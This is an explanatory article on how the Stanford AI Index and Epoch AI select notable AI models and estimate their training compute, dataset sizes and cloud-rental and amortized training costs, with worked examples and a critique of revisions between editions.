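# How Nestor Maslej's AI Index and Epoch AI measure the compute and cost of training AI models

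## The AI Index, Epoch AI and the models they count

The AI Index is an annual report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project, and has followed the field since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Each edition collects figures on research, model performance, investment, jobs, law and public opinion. The research chapter includes estimates of how much computation and data developers used to train well-known AI models and, in some editions, how much the training cost.

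Most of the training figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models. They founded the institute after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute was widely read. *Making sense of AI* lists the AI Index as one of Epoch AI's partners. For the 2026 edition, Epoch AI supplied data on the number of models and on their size, training data, training time, training compute and chips. The Index team estimated the carbon emissions itself.

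Nestor Maslej edited the Index for several years, up to and including the 2025 edition. Sha Sajadieh is the lead and editor-in-chief of the ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. Maslej is still one of its authors and contributed to five of its nine chapters, including the research chapter. He also co-wrote the paper that sets out the cost method with Epoch AI researchers, so the Index has had a part in producing the cost estimates it uses.

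The Index also has ties to AI companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google sit on its steering committee, and an outside summary, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists Google and OpenAI among the supporting partners. Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent. For the model counts, it probably matters more that Epoch AI, not the steering committee, decides which models to include.

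### The basic terms

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Adjusting them takes arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final training run, which produced the released model. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, which add up quickly, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

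The Index's charts measure training compute in petaFLOP, or units of 10^15 FLOP. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took about 470 petaFLOP (4.7 × 10^17 FLOP) to train. OpenAI's GPT-4o took an estimated 38 billion petaFLOP (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), roughly 80 million times as much. These figures are totals, but they are easy to confuse with speeds because chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second. A footnote in the 2025 edition defines the petaFLOP as a number of operations per second, although the text on the same page uses it for a total.

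A similar confusion affects growth rates. The overview of the 2026 research chapter, which also circulates separately as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. The chapter later shows that this is the growth rate of the world's total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. A reader who took the first rate for the second would badly underestimate training compute after a few years of compounding.

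The unit of training text is the token, a word or piece of a word. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 10,000 chips running for 90 days use 21.6 million chip-hours. Chips in a training run never sustain their advertised peak speed, and the utilization rate is the share of that peak the run achieves.

The cost of training a model can be measured in several ways. The cloud-rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by what a cloud provider charges to rent the chip. The amortized cost is the part of the hardware's value that the run used up, to which Epoch AI adds the cost of energy. The acquisition cost is the price of buying the whole cluster, and it is far higher because it includes the value the cluster still has when the run ends. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to base rules on compute rather than cost. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which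 a law places duties on a developer.

### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models on June 13, 2026. The Index uses only those that Epoch AI marks as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, a model can enter the database only if it is reliably documented, it learns, and someone has actually trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies although no paper is devoted to it. Epoch AI excludes a theoretical treatise on the same kind of system because it reports no trained model.

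A model in the database then counts as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training run that cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or more than 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark (a standard test);
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
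- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

Epoch AI's documents give different citation thresholds. An older description, the *Epoch Database Guide*, set the threshold at 1,000 citations and had no cost condition. The database's public front page, *AI Models*, still gives 1,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for the change, so it is unclear when the higher threshold took effect, or which threshold applied to the data in any given edition of the Index.

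Staff also use judgment at other points. A benchmark counts as recognized if it has at least 100 citations, has ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Where no such benchmark exists, staff can accept other evidence, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model whose developers compared it with rival forecasts on a weather database.

The 2026 research chapter warns that the data is manually curated and "not a census of all AI models". Epoch AI rates its coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries, and as worse for specialized fields such as audio generation. Only 215 entries date from before 2010. The 2025 edition acknowledged that Epoch AI may overlook releases from countries that get less coverage, and asked readers to report missing models.

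The 2025 edition listed no notable models from academia for 2024. Stanford HAI cautioned that this did not prove universities had produced none, because academic work can take years to collect citations. Other recent models without a big budget, a large user base or a benchmark record may be missing for the same reason. Industry's share of the latest year's models, which was 90.2 percent for 2024 and 91.6 percent for 2025, is therefore likely to be somewhat too high when first published.

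The way models are selected also makes this set less reliable for studying compute and cost. A model can qualify as notable by being expensive, and the threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $200 million to train, another must have cost $2 million to qualify on cost alone. When a developer releases a family of related models, Epoch AI also prefers the version that used the most compute. Both rules tilt the set toward expensive models. The average compute of notable models is therefore a poor guide to the average compute of AI models, and some of its growth could come from the selection rules. Figures for the very largest runs are less affected, because those runs would enter the database under almost any rule.

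### How the counts change after publication

Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years to its database. It aims to enter the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Each edition of the Index uses a snapshot of the database, and a later snapshot gives different totals for the same year. The totals below come from the charts in the two editions that sort notable models by type of access.

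| Year of release | 2025 edition (snapshot of March 17, 2025) | 2026 edition (snapshot of February 12, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

The total for 2024 grew by 37 models, or 61 percent, in eleven months. Some models in the database have no access label, but that can't explain most of the increase, because the 2025 edition's separate breakdown by sector also adds up to 61 models for 2024. Most of the difference must be models that Epoch AI added, or came to regard as notable, after March 2025.

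The numbers available for the 2025 edition showed that releases of notable models had dropped by 42 percent in a year. Stanford HAI suggested that the causes might include ever larger training runs, the growing complexity of the technology and the difficulty of finding new modeling approaches. The newer numbers show a drop of 18 percent. The suggested causes may still be real, but the decline they would explain is much smaller.

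The same caution applies to the 2026 edition, whose overview lists 95 notable models for 2025 and 98 for 2024. Four late entries for 2025 would reverse the order if the 2024 total didn't change. The snapshot was also taken more than a month earlier in the year than the previous edition's, which left less time to find missing models. If the 2025 total grew in the same proportion as the 2024 total did, it would reach about 150. One year's revision is weak evidence for that forecast, and Epoch AI may have become faster at finding models, but these figures are not enough to conclude that the release of notable models has slowed.

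Comparing counts from different editions is even more misleading. Stanford HAI reports that releases of notable models fell in all major geographic areas in 2025, but figures from two editions appear to show growth. In the 2025 edition, the United States had 40 notable models for 2024 and China had 15. In the 2026 edition, they have 50 and 30 for 2025. The reported decline can only be true if the revised figures for 2024 are above 50 and 30. A trend therefore has to use figures for all years from the same snapshot of the data.

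Late additions also cannot explain why the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, or why those for 2019 and 2020 fell by four each. Footnotes in both editions mention only that Epoch AI adds models. Raising the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 would produce losses of this kind, since older models are the most likely to have qualified through citations. That may be the cause, but staff may instead have reclassified some entries or changed their release dates.

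### The history of the cost figures

The Index first published estimates of training costs in its 2023 edition. In 2024 it began a new series with Epoch AI, based on the price of renting chips in the cloud, so comparing a cost in the 2023 edition with one in a later edition may mix two methods. Stanford HAI later called the 2024 figures its "initial estimates", which is true only of the series with Epoch AI.

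The 2025 edition updated the series. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI collected the length of each training run, the type and number of chips and the utilization rate from academic papers, press releases and technical reports, and the Index gave the resulting costs in inflation-adjusted dollars. The editors, led by Maslej for the last time, took the results as confirmation that training had become much more expensive. They also acknowledged that Epoch AI could estimate costs for only a handful of 2024 models, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, because companies were disclosing less and less about their training.

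The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs, and missing data is one likely reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of their most resource-intensive models without disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Epoch AI can still estimate the training compute of such models, from benchmark scores if necessary, but estimating the rental cost also requires knowing the chip type and how many hours the chips ran, which benchmark scores do not reveal.

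Missing data is probably not the whole explanation. The 2026 chapter also dropped the 2025 chapter's section on inference cost (the price of using a model after training), even though developers publish those prices. The editors may just have reorganized the chapter under its new lead. Readers who want newer cost estimates than those in the 2025 edition can look in Epoch AI's model database, which is free to download and still lists cost among its fields.

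## Estimating training compute and dataset size

By November 2026 Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models, and 1,429 of them had a figure for training compute, according to Epoch AI's guide to the database fields. If a developer has published the figure, Epoch AI enters it directly. If not, Epoch AI's *Estimation* tells staff to count the operations from the model's size and training data or, failing that, to work from the chips and the length of the run. As a last resort, they infer compute from benchmark scores. Each entry has a label for its method. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces these labels, which include one for compute estimated from a known training cost.

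### Counting the operations

For each token of training text, a language model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), and the training program then works out how to adjust each parameter (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much. Together they give a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

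The last term means every token the model processes, so a second pass through the same text doubles it.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI lists its dataset at about 16 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13), or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Rounding in the token count could explain the difference. Meta may well have used the same rule to set its budget, though, so the match is weak evidence about how much arithmetic the chips did.

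The factor of 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the emissions from training, puts the usual range at 5 to 8. The rule can also overestimate compute by counting parameters that require almost no calculation. For the original Transformer of 2017, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. Most of the excess comes from the tables in which the model looks up each token, which hold 62 million of its 213 million parameters. In Llama 3.1-405B such a table accounts for only about half a percent of the parameters, so this error mostly affects small, older models.

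Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Epoch AI therefore counts only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, as does *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's entry, while counting all 235 billion would give 5.1 × 10^25, more than the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. If a developer publishes only the total size of such a model, the rule can overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

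### Working from the hardware

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the utilization rate. Llama 2-70B, an earlier Meta model, is a good test because Meta published its chip-hours as well as its size and data. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI's notes assume a utilization rate of 40 percent. The table also shows results for 30 and 50 percent, the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs.

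| Method for Llama 2-70B | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Counting: 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Hardware, 30 percent utilization | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Hardware, 40 percent utilization | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Hardware, 50 percent utilization | 9.7 × 10^23 |

At 40 percent utilization the two methods differ by 9 percent, and at 43.5 percent they agree. The database entry is 8.1 × 10^23, between the two estimates. It also lists a utilization rate of 41.9 percent, which is the rate that converts the published chip-hours into that figure. Epoch AI probably calculated the rate from the compute estimate, so it isn't an independent check on the estimate.

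The same check is harder for Llama 3.1-405B. Its training took 38 billion petaFLOP in total and, Stanford HAI reports, lasted about 90 days, which implies an average of about 4,900 petaFLOP per second. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, the cluster would need a peak speed of roughly 10,000 to 16,000 petaFLOP per second. A full hardware estimate would start from the chip count and a measured utilization rate. The run's total is nearly eight million times its average rate per second, which shows how far the 2025 edition's mistaken petaFLOP footnote could mislead readers.

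Epoch AI usually has to guess utilization. It has a rate for only 63 models, 2 percent of the database, and for the rest it uses a rate from similar models of the same period. Even a published rate can mislead, because some developers count all the operations their chips perform, including repeated work that adds nothing to the model. Epoch AI prefers a measure that excludes this work.

Number formats are another source of error. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so their peak speed depends on the format. Epoch AI assumed that ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, used a 16-bit format because a major company had trained it in 2020. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the missing details about format and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four. Counting operations avoids this problem, but neither method adjusts the total for precision. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit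 operation the same as a 32-bit one, although it takes less work.

### Training after pre-training

Both methods are easiest to apply to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favor whatever led to high scores. The factor of 6 no longer applies at this stage, because generating an attempt requires only forward passes, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the developer may discard many attempts without training on them. An estimate based on the size of the pre-training dataset also leaves this stage out, because that dataset doesn't include the attempts.

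Epoch AI's documentation is not entirely clear about where training after pre-training belongs. The guide to the fields defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), while the estimation page assigns fine-tuning to its own column, which has figures for only 260 models. The training-time field covers every phase, including reinforcement learning, so a hardware estimate based on it can be higher than a count of pre-training operations even if both are correct. For a model with a lot of reinforcement learning, the count is better read as a lower bound.

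### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither the size of a model nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its staff fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which they know both, and read off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. They combine the results from many benchmarks, check whether the estimate holds up when they leave some scores out, and take into account whatever they know about the developer's chips.

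The method depends on the undisclosed model turning compute into performance about as efficiently as the comparison models. A developer with better data or algorithms could reach the same score with less compute, so the estimate would be too high. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI tried to limit this error by using only comparison models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The curves also flatten near the top, so a small difference in score there can mean a large difference in compute. Because the estimates are based on an assumed link between compute and performance, Epoch AI warns against using them to study that link.

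### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence labels. According to its change log, these labels have represented 90 percent confidence intervals since June 2024.

| Label | Error in either direction | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer's own technical details |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | A detailed leak, or a trustworthy but vague source |
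| Speculative | Factor of 31 | A comparison with models of similar ability |

The label describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain, so an entry with a precise parameter count can be Speculative because of its compute. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of an estimate that would usually be Speculative, because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The database lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Taken literally, the Speculative label means the true figure is between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26, or from less than Llama 2-70B to more than any training run known to Epoch AI. The evidence on GPT-4 may well support a narrower range, since the label is only a broad category. Epoch AI marks Speculative entries with a question mark on its own charts.

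### Dataset size and tokens processed

Epoch AI counts each distinct example in a dataset once, no matter how often the model trains on it, as Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains. The compute rule uses the number of tokens processed, which equals the dataset size only if the model goes through the whole dataset exactly once.

The size of a dataset often differs from the number of tokens a model processes in training, because text can be repeated. The Pythia research models processed about 300 billion tokens, but one version of their dataset, with duplicates removed, held only 207 billion, which makes about 1.5 passes according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes a copy of a smaller GPT-3 model that was trained on 300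 billion tokens by repeating 112 billion tokens of text. Using 112 billion in the rule would make the compute estimate 63 percent too low. Epoch AI has the number of passes for only 22 percent of its models, so readers often can't convert between dataset size and tokens processed.

The unit of dataset size is also uncertain. Epoch AI's older guide measured language datasets in words and gave a formula for converting tokens into words. Our World in Data's page now gives the unit as tokens in one place and as words in another. Stanford HAI labels its chart of dataset sizes in tokens.

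The 2025 edition of the Index gives GPT-3 374 billion tokens of training data, but OpenAI trained it on 300 billion, the number that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) also lists. With 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.1 × 10^23 in Epoch AI's database, while 374 billion would give 3.9 × 10^23. Epoch AI's compute figure is therefore consistent with OpenAI's token count and does not depend on the Index's higher one.

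The larger number is probably a count of words. At the common conversion of three words to four tokens, 374 billion words are about 499 billion tokens, the combined size of the text collections OpenAI assembled for GPT-3. The model would then have processed fewer tokens than its dataset contained. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original paper, is consistent with this, since it describes drawing text without replacement until a pass was complete. If the larger number does count words, Epoch AI recorded the full dataset correctly under its old definition, and Stanford HAI relabeled words as tokens.

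### How fast compute and data are growing

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reported that the training compute of notable models was doubling about every five months and the size of language datasets about every eight. At these rates, compute grows about 5.3-fold per year and dataset size about 2.8-fold.

Epoch AI's current estimate of compute growth is similar but covers only frontier language models, those among the top five in training compute. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold growth per year. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, a September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave a slower rate of 4.4-fold per year. Over five years, compute would grow about 4,100-fold at the 2025 edition's rate and about 1,650-fold at the slower rate.

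Epoch AI puts the growth of language datasets at 3.7-fold per year, a doubling about every 6.4 months. That is clearly faster than the rate in the 2025 edition, but the newest models on the page date from August 2025, and the November 2026 dashboard has no rate for datasets. Under the compute rule, if compute grows fivefold in a year and the tokens processed grow 3.7-fold, active parameters need to grow only about 1.35-fold. This calculation is rough because the two rates cover different sets of models, but it suggests that more data accounts for most of the recent growth in compute.

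### Estimates without disclosure

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that compute "can be estimated even when not directly reported" and finds clear growth. In the same paragraph, it warns that the recent comparison between American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated", because American developers have not reported their training compute. The estimates may be good enough to show growth but too rough to compare the two countries' models.

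Epoch AI relies more on its weaker methods when information is missing. Its staff cannot count operations without parameter and token counts, and they cannot estimate compute from hardware if they know only the chip type. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across model releases, credits developers with disclosing hardware only if they publish both the type and the amount used for that particular model. Epoch AI knows the chip type for 1,199 models, the number of chips for 860 and the training time for 558.

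Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Even a 31-fold error in a single estimate could not account for that growth; all the recent estimates would have to be far too high.

The comparison between countries is less reliable. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported that the compute of the ten largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold per year since late 2021, compared with fivefold per year for the rest of the world since 2018. At those rates, the gap widens about 4.6-fold in three years. For example, an American model might appear to have used ten times as much compute as a Chinese one. If both estimates are Confident and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about fivefold, and the American model very probably did use more. If one of them is Speculative, the uncertainty is nearly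 fortyfold, and the Chinese model could have used more.

Averaging over many models would reduce only errors that differ from model to model. If American developers have become more efficient than the developers of the models used for comparison, benchmark scores would overstate the compute of all their undisclosed models. If Epoch AI's estimates leave out much of the reinforcement learning used to train these models, the estimates would be too low. Published token counts and chip-hours would resolve much of this uncertainty, as they did for Llama 2-70B.

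## Turning chip-hours into dollars

The estimated cost of training one model can vary more than sixfold depending on how researchers price the chip-hours. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which Maslej co-wrote, uses three methods. One gives the cloud-rental cost, which the AI Index publishes, and another gives the amortized cost. The third covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and staff, but is applied to only four models. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized method for frontier models wherever the data allows it, though the rental method needs less information.

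### Choosing a rental price

The rental method multiplies the chip-hours by an hourly price. If a developer hasn't published its chip-hours, Epoch AI can estimate them by dividing the training compute by the speed the chips achieved, so any error in the compute estimate carries over into the cost. Often there isn't enough information to do this either. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), 138 models were large enough for the cost analysis, and Epoch AI could estimate a cost for 48 of them.

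Choosing the price takes more judgment. Cottier and colleagues had 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023. To match one to a model, they first guess the cloud provider from the developer, using Google Cloud for Google's labs and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. They estimate when the developer obtained the chips by starting at the publication date and subtracting the length of the training run plus two months for preparation. If they don't know the length of the run, they use the median in their data, about 33 days. Llama 3.1-405B came out on July 23, 2024, after about 90 days of training, so this rule gives a date in late February 2024. The two months are an educated guess, but they make little difference because the database has few prices and those were stable.

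The researchers then take the rental price closest to that date, by default the rate for customers who commit to three years. Training runs are far shorter, but Cottier and colleagues asked providers for a few custom quotes and found that the real price can be well below the list price. They concluded that the three-year rate was the closest on average to what a developer would be offered.

The 2024 edition of the Index also explains what Epoch AI does when a price is missing. It looks for the same chip from the same provider at another date, then from another provider. It can work out a missing three-year rate from the provider's other rates and usual discount. If the exact version of a chip has no price, it uses one for the general type. Stanford HAI's footnote on the inflation adjustment does not give a base year.

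### Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3

When a developer has published its chip-hours, readers can work out the hourly price behind a figure in the Index. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1-405B, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes, and Stanford HAI put the cost at $170 million in the 2025 edition:

$170 million ÷ 30.84 million chip-hours ≈ $5.51 per chip-hour

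The $5.51 price looks high, though it would be different if Epoch AI used another count of chip-hours. In a later estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and gave $2 as the general industry trend.

The choice of price matters a lot for comparisons with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for its low cost. DeepSeek (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips but assumed a rental price of $2 per hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this.

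| Model | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Cost at $5.51 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 30.84 million | $62 million | $170 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million | $15.4 million |

The Index's cost figure for Llama is 30 times DeepSeek's own figure for its model. At equal prices per chip-hour, Llama cost 11 times as much. The rest of the gap comes from the different prices assumed, although an H800 may well have been somewhat cheaper to rent than an H100.

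DeepSeek's chip-hours look plausible, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some people have doubted them too. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, that is about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. The same calculation for Llama 3.1-405B also gives about 340 trillion, so DeepSeek's chips didn't have to work any faster than Meta's, and DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. This comparison assumes that DeepSeek's token count is correct. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and predicts a similar total, about 2.5 million chip-hours.

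### The amortized method

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but its hardware loses value. Cottier and colleagues start with a chip's purchase price and add a share of the cost of the server and network. For three types of Nvidia chip, they found that a full server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the chips inside it, and they use the average, 1.64, when they don't know the ratio. They then multiply by 1.23 to cover networking, which makes up about 19 percent of the cost of a cluster.

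Most of the loss in value comes from progress in chip design. The computing performance a dollar buys grows by about 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, or 1.38-fold, so after a year the hardware is worth about 72 percent of its original price. The cost of a run is the value lost while it lasts:

amortized hardware cost ≈ value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, and the hardware loses value at a rate of about 32 percent per year (0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32). The formula uses a straight-line approximation, so for a run lasting a whole year it would give a loss of 32 percent instead of the exact 28 percent. Most runs are much shorter, which makes the error smaller.

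An Nvidia A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying that by 1.66 for its share of the server and 1.23 for its share of the network brings the cost to about $30,600. If training starts a year after the chip became available, the remaining value is about $22,200. One chip-hour then costs $22,200 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760, or about 82 cents.

Cottier and colleagues add the cost of energy, multiplying the chip-hours by the power the hardware draws and the electricity price, with an allowance for cooling and other overhead. Energy averages 9 percent of the amortized total, which would bring the cost of an A100-hour to about 90 cents.

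The cost estimates are not very sensitive to the depreciation rate. At a rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude per year, they fall by 15 percent on average, and at 0.18 they rise by 10 percent. Faster depreciation makes the hardware worth less when training starts but increases the share of its value that the run uses up, and these effects partly cancel.

By the same formula, a 90-day run on year-old hardware uses up about 6 percent of the purchase price. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an acquisition cost of $800 million and an amortized cost of $40 million, or 5 percent. The acquisition cost shows how much capital a company needs before it can train such a model.

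### Where rental and amortized costs differ

The table compares rental costs from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Index with amortized costs from a table by Epoch AI. The amortized costs are heavily rounded and in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Cloud-rental cost | Amortized cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $78 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $191 million | $30 million | 6.4 |
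| Llama 3.1-405B | $170 million | $50 million | 3.4 |
| Grok-2 | $107 million | $30 million | 3.6 |

In the paper's data, which ends in 2023, rental costs are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expect the rental method to overestimate the cost of frontier models, because their developers usually own the hardware or have a private deal with a provider. A summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), adds that rental prices already include energy and networking, so adding those costs separately would count them twice.

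The gap is wider for Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-2, both from 2024. Llama's amortized cost is about $1.62 per chip-hour, within the range Epoch AI later assumed for H100 rental prices. Much of the gap for Llama therefore seems to come from the Index's high rental price, not from what Meta saved by owning its chips.

Gemini Ultra has the widest gap because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. They calculated that a fourth-generation chip, the TPU v4, cost about $2,200 to manufacture, which is probably too low because it excludes research and development. An Nvidia chip with the same performance would have cost about $12,100, which is probably too high because it includes Nvidia's markup. They settled on the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200. A two-year-old TPU v4 then costs Google about 20 cents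 per hour before energy, by the formula above. An A100 of the same age costs 59 cents and is only slightly faster.

The chips' age lowered the estimate further. Google trained Gemini Ultra about two years after it announced the TPU v4, and Cottier and colleagues calculate that the chips had lost roughly half their value by then. The rental figure is what an outside customer might have paid Google for the same chip-hours. It is somewhat relevant to Google too, since the company could have rented out those chips, but it isn't what Google spent.

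Which model was more expensive depends on the method. Gemini Ultra cost about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4 by the rental method but three-quarters as much by the amortized method.

### Costs beyond the final run

All these figures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total compute, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They have little evidence for this, but it is fairly consistent. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The final run of BLOOM, a large open research model, used 37 percent of its project's energy, which implies that total compute was 2.7 times that of the final run. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14 percent to the compute used for the largest, and OpenAI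 must have run other experiments.

Staff are the other large expense. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost if company shares are included, and 19 to 33 percent if they are not. The researchers counted the people credited on each model, assumed how much of their time they had spent on it and multiplied by typical pay. They consider Gemini Ultra's 49 percent unusually high, because 941 people were credited on the model and it ran on cheap hardware.

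Even the full development estimate excludes the cost of acquiring data, the data center buildings and the people who run them. It also leaves out interest on hardware loans. A cloud provider has to recover some of these costs from its customers, so the rental price probably includes part of them.

For GPT-4, experiments and other development work raise the amortized hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million. Since hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs in the four models, the total was probably between $140 million and $190 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that training cost more than $100 million. That exceeds both final-run estimates but fits the development estimate if he was including experiments. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates the cost at half a billion dollars. It starts from leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute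 and data in 2022, so its estimate may include work on other products.

The dispute over DeepSeek-V3 is largely about the same distinction. In the 2025 AI Index, Stanford HAI put the model's cost at about $6 million and noted that some reports dispute this because salaries, capital spending and research would make the development cost much higher. Those reports are probably right about the development cost, but DeepSeek never claimed to include it, and said in its paper that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

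If the range of 1.2 to 4 applies to DeepSeek, its total compute would have cost between $6.7 million and $22 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding staff costs. Even that range could be too low, because DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3, and its cost table has no entry for training R1. The comparison with Llama 3.1-405B still holds, because the chip-hours for that model don't cover Meta's whole research program either.

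### Errors and checks

To estimate the error in their cost estimates, Cottier and colleagues gave each input a plausible range and ran a simulation that drew values at random. The table gives the resulting 90 percent intervals as multiples of each estimate.

| Type of cost | Models trained on GPUs, such as Nvidia's | Models trained on Google's TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 0.3 to 4 | 0.2 to 5 |
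| Acquisition | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 4 |

GPT-4's amortized cost could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million, and Gemini Ultra's from $6 million to $150 million. These ranges overlap too much to show which model cost less to train. The largest sources of error are the price of the chips, which is uncertain by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs, and the number of chip-hours, which is uncertain by a factor of three.

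The paper's uncertainty table has no interval for cloud-rental costs, the kind the Index publishes, but these costs depend on the same chip-hours. A threefold error in chip-hours would put GPT-4's $78 million cost between $26 million and $234 million, even if the hourly price were right. For Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's published chip-hours remove most of that uncertainty. The hourly price is still uncertain, since $5.51 is nearly four times the low end of Epoch AI's later range.

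Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with reported costs for only two models.

| Model | Cost based on developers' reports | Cloud-rental estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | About $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

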